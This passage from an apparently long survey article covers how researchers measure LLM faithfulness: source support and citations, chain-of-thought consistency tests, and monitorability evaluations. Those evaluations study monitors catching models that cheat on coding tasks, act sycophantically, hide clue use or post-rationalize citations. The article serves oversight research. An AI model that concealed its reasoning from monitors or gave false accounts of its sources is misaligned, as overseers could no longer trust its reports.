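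However, the match depends on altering the passage. With the original passage, a reader could tell as little about where the answer "Bernadette" came from as about where "Berlin" came from. Ju and colleagues define faithfulness as support from the context, but they also argue that only a conflict can separate genuine context-following from "incidental agreement". On their definition, an answer that agrees with the passage by accident is faithful, so they would need to exclude it only if they also cared whether the model used the passage.

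When an ordinary passage supports a model's answer, the model may still have used the passage most of the time. Brink and colleagues applied their probes to questions that a model could answer either from the passage or from memory, and the probes attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. They had trained the probes on cases where the answer could have come from only one of the two, so the accuracy of this figure is uncertain.

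A model can also follow the passage but explain its answer inaccurately. Suppose it answers "Kiyomori" and adds that it remembers the name from a history of Lourdes. The passage supports the name and the model got it from there, so the explanation is false. A test of context-faithfulness would still give this response full marks, because it checks only the name. Source faithfulness therefore overlaps with the causal condition for a good citation. It overlaps with reasoning faithfulness only when the answer includes a citation or another remark about its origin.

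Altered passages show which source a model followed only if the alteration is complete. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. A model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers would count its answer as coming from memory. In 31% to 95% of the cases they had labelled as memory, depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. The Faithfulness-QA dataset may have a similar problem. In one of its published examples, the question is where the rufiyaa is the currency and the expected answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage, as printed, still says the Maldives. Ju and colleagues checked 200 samples and found no leftover names, but this example comes from the half of the dataset that they did not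 sample.

Models can also notice that a passage has been altered. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the passage's value, gave the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. A test that only counts one value or the other has no category for this answer, although it may be the most informative one for a reader.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word in another sense in *Trust or Abstain?*. They asked models about 69,000 questions with and without a passage and checked whether each answer was correct. Their "context faithfulness" is accuracy on questions where only the answer given with the passage is correct, and their "knowledge faithfulness" is accuracy where only the answer from memory is correct. If a passage names Kiyomori and a model answers "Bernadette", Ju and colleagues would count the answer as unfaithful, while Zhu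 and colleagues would count it towards the model's knowledge faithfulness. The relation *F* can cover this use too, with the facts as a third original, but a score labelled only "faithfulness" could then refer to any of the three.

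## The case that both are only agreement between texts

A sceptic can accept that the two properties have different definitions and still doubt that anyone has measured faithfulness to reasoning. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness but argue that existing tests only compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine its reasoning process. Source checkers also compare texts, so if Parcalabescu and Frank are right, both kinds of score measure how well texts agree.

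### The self-consistency argument

Most of the tests Parcalabescu and Frank criticize edit the model's input or reasoning and check whether its output changes. One test inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. Hint tests do the same with a suggested answer. Another test puts a mistake in the chain of thought. In their example, a model works out that 3! (1 × 2 × 3) is 6, the tester changes the 6 in its reasoning to an 8, and the model still answers 6. The reasoning fails the test because changing it didn't change the answer.

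Each verdict depends only on what the model wrote before and after the edit. Parcalabescu and Frank say these tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use one set of internal pathways to choose its answer and another to write its explanation, after training that made the two fit together. Its outputs would then be consistent even though the explanation did not describe how it chose the answer.

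A pass is also provisional, because the next edit might expose an inconsistency that the earlier ones missed. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours. They would prefer something like a lie detector, which picks up signs that the suspect cannot easily suppress. (This is a generous view of lie detectors.)

They also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks, and the tests disagreed widely. On one task, the share of Llama 2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. This is weaker evidence than the argument about pathways, because one of the tests could still be a fair measure of faithfulness even though they cannot all accurately measure the same property.

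### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited questions. It compares which parts of the input the model relied on for its answer with those it relied on for its explanation:

1. Estimate how much each input token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the answer. The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It hides different combinations of tokens and averages how much each token raises the answer's probability when it is added back.
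2. Divide each value by the sum of all the values, ignoring minus signs in the sum. This gives a ratio between −1 and 1, which is negative if the token made the answer less likely.
3. Calculate the same ratios for every token of the explanation, then average them over the explanation.
4. Compare the two lists of ratios by their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the input in the same proportions, and −1 means that their ratios were exactly opposite.

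Take the heart disease example again, with invented numbers and only two inputs, each treated as one token:

| What the model sees | Probability of answering "heart disease" |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 |
| Chest pain | 0.18 |
| Age | 0.60 |
| Age and chest pain | 0.80 |

Age raises the probability by 0.50 on its own and by 0.62 when chest pain is already included, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.56. Chest pain raises it by 0.08 on its own and by 0.20 when age is already included, so its Shapley value is 0.14. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.70, gives ratios of 0.8 for age and 0.2 for chest pain.

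Now suppose that the model's explanation mentions only chest pain, and that the explanation's ratios are the reverse: 0.2 for age and 0.8 for chest pain. Then:

CC-SHAP = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.47

An explanation with ratios of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.99. Real scores are usually far lower, and Parcalabescu and Frank mark averages of 0.10 or more as high.

CC-SHAP does not account for what the explanation means. Suppose the model used the patient's age to reach its answer but wrote "I ignored the patient's age". It would probably also rely heavily on the age in the input to write that sentence, so the score could be close to 1 even though the sentence is false.

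Parcalabescu and Frank have a more general reason for still calling CC-SHAP a consistency measure. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to two outputs, and the same words could contribute equally to both through different computations. They think that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's inner workings than the earlier tests, but that a real measure of faithfulness would have to analyse the weights and circuits that connect input to output.

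### What an edited input can show

One reply is that comparing outputs can reveal causes. The model gave different answers for Mayne and colleagues' two patients, who differed only in age. Its computation must therefore depend on age somehow, even though nobody looked inside it, and an explanation in which age played no part would be false. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure without showing how.

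A source checker could not show anything similar, because it never runs the model. Tests of reasoning do compare texts, as Parcalabescu and Frank argue, but the experimenter controls the conditions under which the model writes them. "Only agreement between texts" is therefore a fair description of source checkers but too dismissive of these tests.

In these tests, a changed answer can reveal a factor that the explanation left out, but no number of edits can show that the explanation is complete. Even a changed answer can be misread. In the inserted-word test, as its designers acknowledge, a new word may shift the model's focus to other parts of the question, so the model may not have based its new answer on the word itself.

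Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use causal mediation analysis to divide a hint's effect on the answer into the part that passes through the chain of thought and the part that bypasses it. They found that a hint could act through the reasoning text even when that text never mentioned the hint. In their view, such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any written account has to compress what happens inside the model.

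*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), by the same two researchers, tests whether such metrics can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. In one example, one version of a model is edited to accept that Berlin is the capital of France, and another to accept that London is. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first. Across four tasks and two models, none of the seven metrics consistently beat chance. When the explanation followed the answer on an analogy task, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher 90% of the time for one model and 35% for the other. The edits for that task often failed, which may partly explain these results.

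In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made these edits by adding the false facts to the prompt. The explanation faithful to the model's reasoning was therefore often also the one the prompt supported, so a source checker could presumably have picked it out. The two properties are hard to tell apart in this experiment, as they are with altered passages.

### Evidence from inside the model

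People who accept the sceptical argument have drawn opposite conclusions from it. One is that researchers need to look inside the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer without further verification. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's reasoning.

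Their most useful example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the computation found some internal features that did exact arithmetic and others that worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as children learn at school. The description is coherent and leads to the right answer, so Barez and colleagues class this kind of omission as detectable only by examining the model's internals. They don't require internal evidence for every failure, since editing the prompt can expose the influence of a hint, and a careful reader can notice when a model has silently corrected a mistake.

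*NeuroFaith* (2025) turns the demand into a score, the proportion of an explanation's concepts that matter to the model's internal processing. But an explanation that names one concept that matters and omits ten others would score 100%, so the measure would not catch Haiku's omission.

Evidence from inside a model can also turn out to be about text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes on the activations (internal values) of DeepSeek-14B as it reread its own analyses of computer code. The probes detected whether an analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with scores of 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its verdict.

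Li and colleagues then removed the component of the activations that one probe had used. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. This is better evidence because it is an intervention, but chance could explain a difference this small.

A newer approach translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a sentence can be plausible and still wrong. If it describes the model as deciding to soften bad news, researchers still have to use it to predict what the model would do under an intervention, then test that prediction. Looking inside a model gives them more places to intervene, but they can't accept the resulting explanation without testing it. Parcalabescu and Frank also admit that nobody knows how much the computations behind an answer and its explanation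 can differ before the explanation becomes unfaithful.

### Measuring monitorability instead

The opposite conclusion is that most practical uses of a chain of thought don't require anyone to establish that it is faithful. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues hold that monitorability is the key property for overseeing a model while it runs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines this as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The definition doesn't require the reasoning to describe the computation accurately. The property may be a form of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint or took "Berlin" from document 1.

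OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input or surroundings and see whether its behaviour changes. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the intervention was the reason.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
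- Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the output that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the main score as the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

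Tests that use interventions need a correction, because some models would have behaved the same way without the intervention. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a related score that credits the monitor only for behaviour the intervention caused. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time with a hint and 20% of the time without it. The hint accounts for at least 40 of every 60 such answers, or two thirds. A monitor that flags half of the 60 scores 0.5 ÷ 0.67, or 0.75.

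OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of 2025 fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, and further reinforcement learning (training by reward) had little effect in the two training runs it examined. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. The main exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low.

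OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. The models' reasoning before they replied helped the monitor more than the replies did, which is a reason not to treat a model's explanation to the user as a substitute for its chain of thought.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It suggests thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a narrative. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the work should appear on the scratchpad, whether or not the model describes its reasons honestly.

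To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed all ten times they tried, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer then almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which it plausibly hid both the steps and the clue.

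METR illustrates the difference between an honest account and an informative one with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model misreports where the calculation came from, but anyone can follow it. METR calls this unfaithful in the strict sense and faithful in a relaxed one.

METR then had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. This detector identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the rest. It still identified 99% on average when the clues were so simple that models often left them out of their reasoning. The comparison cases were problems that the models could sometimes solve unaided, so the two groups differed in more than the use of a clue.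 The instructions that made models use the clues also produced some odd reasoning, which probably made detection easier.

Some researchers do not think monitorability can replace faithfulness. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) calculate monitorability from faithfulness and verbosity, meaning whether the reasoning lists every factor needed for the task. They found that a model could appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it left out important factors. However, their faithfulness component checks whether the reasoning mentions a planted cue, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies to it too.

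### What a monitor's success covers

A monitor can succeed without getting any information from the reasoning. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and asked a monitor whether this had changed the model's response. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but it also had the correct answer, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well.

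A monitor can also fail when it has the relevant information. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, reasoning and final answer from each of DeepSeek-14B's security analyses, along with a reference answer. The jury graded 42% of the analyses correctly, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. All three models accepted one confident account of a memory error that could not have happened. These were errors in the jury's judgement, so they are not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

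Training can affect faithfulness and monitorability differently. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reason more briefly. Faithfulness, as measured by Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models became less consistent. Monitorability mostly held up.

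One of the models, Olmo3-7B, had based its diabetes predictions on patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning had named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its reasoning still emphasized glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitorability tests covered sycophancy and the influence of cognitive biases. A monitor could do well on both and still miss the change in the diabetes predictions.

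OpenAI acknowledges that each of its evaluations covers a single aspect of reasoning and that many properties remain untested. A test can also yield too few cases to be informative. When *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's public evaluations, the model never misbehaved on the only outcome-property dataset, so a monitor had no misbehaviour to detect.

METR expects monitoring to work best for complex behaviour and warns that simple behaviour, such as favouring a group when reviewing a résumé, may leave no trace in the chain of thought. Post-rationalization, as in the Berlin example, is probably simple in this sense. METR's detector did catch simple clues, but the problems were too hard to solve honestly, so a sudden correct answer looked suspicious in a way that a correct answer about Berlin would not.

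## Whether a correct citation shows that the source was used

A reader can check that a citation is correct by reading the cited document. Researchers have to change something and run the model again to learn whether it used that document. Some have added words to a document the model did not cite, to see whether the model would cite it instead. Others have edited the model's internal values, or altered a fact in the passages and checked which version the model repeats.

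### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where an answer came from, irrelevant additions to the input should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. For each question from a set of 1,444 that real users had asked, they gave the model five short Wikipedia passages. The test then had four steps:

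1. The model answers and attaches citations to short pieces of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers copy one of these pieces, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its inputs.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the copied words.

They altered three kinds of document:

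| Document that received the words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The low rate for random documents suggests that matching words are not usually enough and that the topic has to fit too. When the topic did fit, a phrase of a few words led to a citation more than half the time.

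These percentages leave out many cases. The second answer repeated the original statement only 63% to 70% of the time. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, but the researchers had built 1,344, and counting all of them would lower it to 8.6%. If the other rates use the same kind of denominator, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

Command R+ may also be unusually prone to this behaviour. It first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, so it chooses the words before it adds the citations. It can also cite several documents for the same phrase, so the altered document could gain a citation without the original losing its own.

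### A control with nothing planted

In 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their prompt required every sentence to end with exactly one citation, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost one. They planted whichever four consecutive words of the sentence had the most letters in total, and they always left the originally cited passage in the input.

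In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited that summary.

Their main improvement was to ask how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

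For a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the second term is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for that sentence. The results for the base model were:

| Question set | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
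|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for the first three sets, which use Wikipedia, at roughly one citation in seven, but the combined counts give 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, so no single figure describes the model. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences lowered the rate.

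When the researchers instead planted the words in a passage taken from another question, they had to measure the control, because an out-of-place passage might attract citations by itself. It rarely did; the control rate across all the models they tested was 17 in 7,625.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. On RAGTruth, the base model's second answer cited the altered passage somewhere in 558 of 623 cases, or 90%. This raw rate is high because the researchers chose passages that the original answers had cited, so it does not by itself show post-rationalization. With nothing planted, the model cited the passages in all 623 cases, which makes the attributable rate −10.4 percentage points. On the other three sets, the raw rates ran from 79% to 84%, and the attributable rates were also negative.

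A stricter count avoids this problem by including only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words. On that count, the effect was positive on all four sets, ranging from 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This criticism may not apply to the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for the same kind of document, because they describe counting citations for the copied statement. It is more doubtful whether they should have kept only the cases where the statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, because they found that the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, since the model had originally written them. That choice, the different model and the limit of one citation per sentence could together explain much of the gap between 57% and 14%.

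### Search agents trained for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes it cite more faithfully. They compared a Qwen model with three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers that match a reference. Khan and Bhuyan gave all four models the same five passages and subtracted the base model's attributable rate from each agent's.

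None of the three models improved on the base model. Search-R1's rate differed from the base model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points, depending on the question set, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9% and the base model's was 2.9%.

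The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. This rules out a large improvement, but the experiment could easily have missed a drop from 14% to 10%. The setting was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several turns but here had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. Still, a null result is to be expected, because the reward does not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right.

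### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the citations in their experiment point to matching wording and do not show where the answer came from. Their results support the claim about wording better than the claim about where the answer came from.

Suppose that two models answer the question about the Joker. Model A takes the name from the passage about Ledger, then places its citation by matching words. Model B gets the name from its training, then places its citation by finding a passage whose meaning fits. After the planting, Model A's citation moves to the cartoon and Model B's stays where it is. The test would therefore count Model A as unfaithful, although it had originally cited the passage it used, and would pass Model B, which had post-rationalized.

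So the planting test detects a way of placing citations, not answers from memory, and the attributable rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often such answers occur. But if four words can move a citation to a cartoon, its earlier position next to the right passage depended partly on wording and is a poor guide to what the model read.

The planted words also change what the passage supports. The altered plot summary mentions the Joker and then ends "Heath Ledger plays the", which a person could reasonably complete. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, and that they have not checked by hand how often this reading applies. The model may have taken its second answer from the planted words, in which case the new citation is faithful. The shorter phrases used by Wallat and colleagues are less open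 to this objection, since "Emperor penguin" is not a claim by itself. But Wallat and colleagues also had to assume, without testing it, that the insertion did not change how the model reached its answer.

A document's layout can also affect whether a model cites it. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of AI search, reformatted 113 documents from prose into bulleted lists, keeping every word in the same order. This changed the citation rate by an estimated 6.7 percentage points, even though list markers add no support for any statement.

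### What happens inside the model when it cites

The method that van Dort and Heuss used to study citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying internal values between runs, is called activation patching. In one run, the model saw the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the other, the document was an unrelated fact of the same grammatical form. The researchers supplied the beginning of the answer and compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens, the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop. The difference between those scores is the model's preference for citing. They rated each patch as follows:

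patch score = (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. A patch that raises it from −2 to 1 scores 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, meaning it restores half of the tendency to cite.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential location. Swapping the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these values indicate that the same name appeared in the document. Many other components also contributed. Disrupting a single attention head (a part that moves information between words) in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one head typically brought back only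 10% to 30%. The researchers take this to mean that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

The internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was relevant, but not among the most decisive locations. Van Dort and Heuss write that the earlier signals come together at the end of the answer, and that a correct answer is necessary but not sufficient for a citation.

They then scaled the components' output. Multiplying it by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, which is some evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes. Multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, but with only 13 cases, the true success rate could be from about 42% to 87%. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, amplifying the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from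 0.1% to 2.4%. The components seem to control how readily the model cites much more than which document it cites.

The patching analysis also used only questions that fitted a single sentence template, and the irrelevant documents contained neither the name in the question nor the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the answer. If the model cited that document as well, the case for name matching would be much stronger.

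### Scoring support and use on the same answers

None of these experiments measures how closely support and use are correlated, which would require scoring the same answers for both. Abbas and colleagues come closest, because their altered passages let them label each answer as coming from the passages or from memory. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

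The models cited sources whether or not they had followed them. Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 of its answers from memory and to 373 of its 390 answers from the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore no evidence that the model had used the source.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment checker, which judges whether the cited passage implies the answer, could identify answers the model had given from memory. It scored 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing scores 0.50. Three other checkers did no better on average. The researchers call the cause structural, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking for agreement cannot reveal that the answer came from memory.

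The argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it cannot explain this result. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so no passage agreed with an answer from memory. None of the 35 passages cited for such answers contained the value given in the answer, compared with 96.5% of those cited for answers from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the answer's date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker did not detect the contradiction and gave the answers from memory a higher average support score, 0.33 against 0.21, which mainly shows that it is bad at detecting a wrong year.

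If support means that the cited passage contains the value, these counts give a correlation of about 0.84 between support and use, where 1 would mean that they always go together. This figure does not apply to ordinary passages either, and an experiment of this design cannot measure the correlation there, because the alteration guarantees that answers from memory lack support.

Even as a measure of use, the method is imperfect, because its results depend on how far the researchers move the dates. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues concede that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence. A model might take a date from a passage that agrees with its memory but reject one that contradicts its memory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation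 of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) similarly warns that synthetic data exaggerates how often models reject their context. The smallest changes are probably the best guide to ordinary use, though a model that normally ignores its passages might start to follow them once they contradict its memory.

Abbas and colleagues also tested ten methods for detecting, without rewriting the passages, whether a model had used them. The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and its score averaged 0.79 across six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell to 0.65 for facts the model could already produce unaided, which are the cases where a reader most needs help. When the researchers used such a method to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags were wrong at every setting.

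Removing documents avoids the problem with altered facts, because the remaining documents still support whatever they supported before. *ProvenAI* offers both kinds of score, but its main run of 7,405 questions left out the removal step, which needs about eleven model runs per question. In the one worked example it reports, on whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one cited document had little influence on the answer, while seven uncited ones changed it. However, the threshold for influence is usually the median score of the ten documents, so about half of them will count as influential for any answer.

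### From influence to support

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the two properties go together on ordinary documents. It uses a benchmark of long documents on which GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. When the benchmark's developers prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write its own citations, the citations scored 19.7 out of 100. Chuang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences whose removal made the same model less likely to generate each statement. Citing those sentences scored 68.9, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o's own citations, even though ContextCite does not check whether a sentence supports the statement.

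Chuang and colleagues also built a reward from the same idea:

reward = log *P*(statement | only the cited sentences) − log *P*(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

A citation earns a high reward if the model would still write the statement from the cited sentences alone and would be unlikely to write it without them. The researchers used this reward to train a model that already cited well, and then to choose among its candidate citations. The model's score on a measure of support rose from 73.8 to 79.1, even though the reward depends entirely on causal influence.

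Abbas and colleagues gave ContextCite a different task and found it no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. Chuang and colleagues asked only which sentences in a long document mattered most to a statement, and the sentence that contains the answer usually matters most. The two results seem to conflict, but a sentence can be the most influential in its document and still have made little difference to what the model wrote.

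Text that strongly influences a statement usually supports it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) relies on this to predict, from a sentence's sensitivity to missing context, whether human annotators marked it as unsupported. When readers take a correct citation as evidence that the source was used, they instead infer influence from support, and that inference is weak for well-known facts.

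A model may also use both the source and its memory when it produces a correct citation. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, compared supported and unsupported citations from two small Llama models. At each citation they measured "parametric force", the size of the change that the model's feed-forward layers make to its internal state. Earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge in these layers. If unsupported citations came from relying too much on memory, they should have shown higher parametric force, but the supported citations showed more. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was confirming the source text against its stored knowledge. Parametric force is a crude measure of memory use, since these layers do other work as well, but a model could plausibly take a fact from the source and also have it stored.

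### Inferring memory from a low support score

Some researchers use support scores alone to infer where an answer came from. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) compared systems that answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents. An LLM judge measured the share of each answer's claims that the cited documents supported. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.528, and Michaels and Johnson concluded that these models had answered "predominantly from pre-trained knowledge".

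The judge had only the answers and the documents. A claim it marked as unsupported may well come from memory, but it may also be a bad inference from a document the model read closely or a synthesis of several documents, or the judge may have made a mistake. Michaels and Johnson had asked for a synthesis, and they note that they used a single judge without calibrating it. They mention examining traces by hand, which could be better evidence, but they give no counts. Running the same questions without the documents would have tested more directly whether the unsupported claims came from memory.

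Their system illustrates the opposite risk. After the model has written its answer, a second program deletes any citation whose text does not entail the claim. This can make the remaining citations more likely to support their claims, but it cannot change how the model arrived at its sentences.

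## How far people agree on what is faithful to a source

Trained annotators who read the same source and output often disagree about whether the output is faithful to the source, and sometimes they all agree on a label that is hard to defend. Researchers use human labels as the correct answers when they test automatic checkers, because people can read the two texts side by side. Being able to compare the texts this way also makes source faithfulness seem easier to measure than reasoning faithfulness.

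### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who call most summaries faithful will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items that the annotators labelled the same way, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected to match if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

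Suppose that two annotators label 100 summaries, with these invented results:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| A: unfaithful | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 88 of the 100 summaries. By chance they would agree on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or 76%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. If each annotator had called half of the summaries unfaithful and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of errors.

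Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, 12% in the example. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the labels. With 172 "faithful" and 28 "unfaithful" labels, two random draws differ 24% of the time, so alpha is also 0.50. Unlike basic kappa, alpha works with more than two annotators and with items that some annotators skipped. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

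### Agreement on hard summaries

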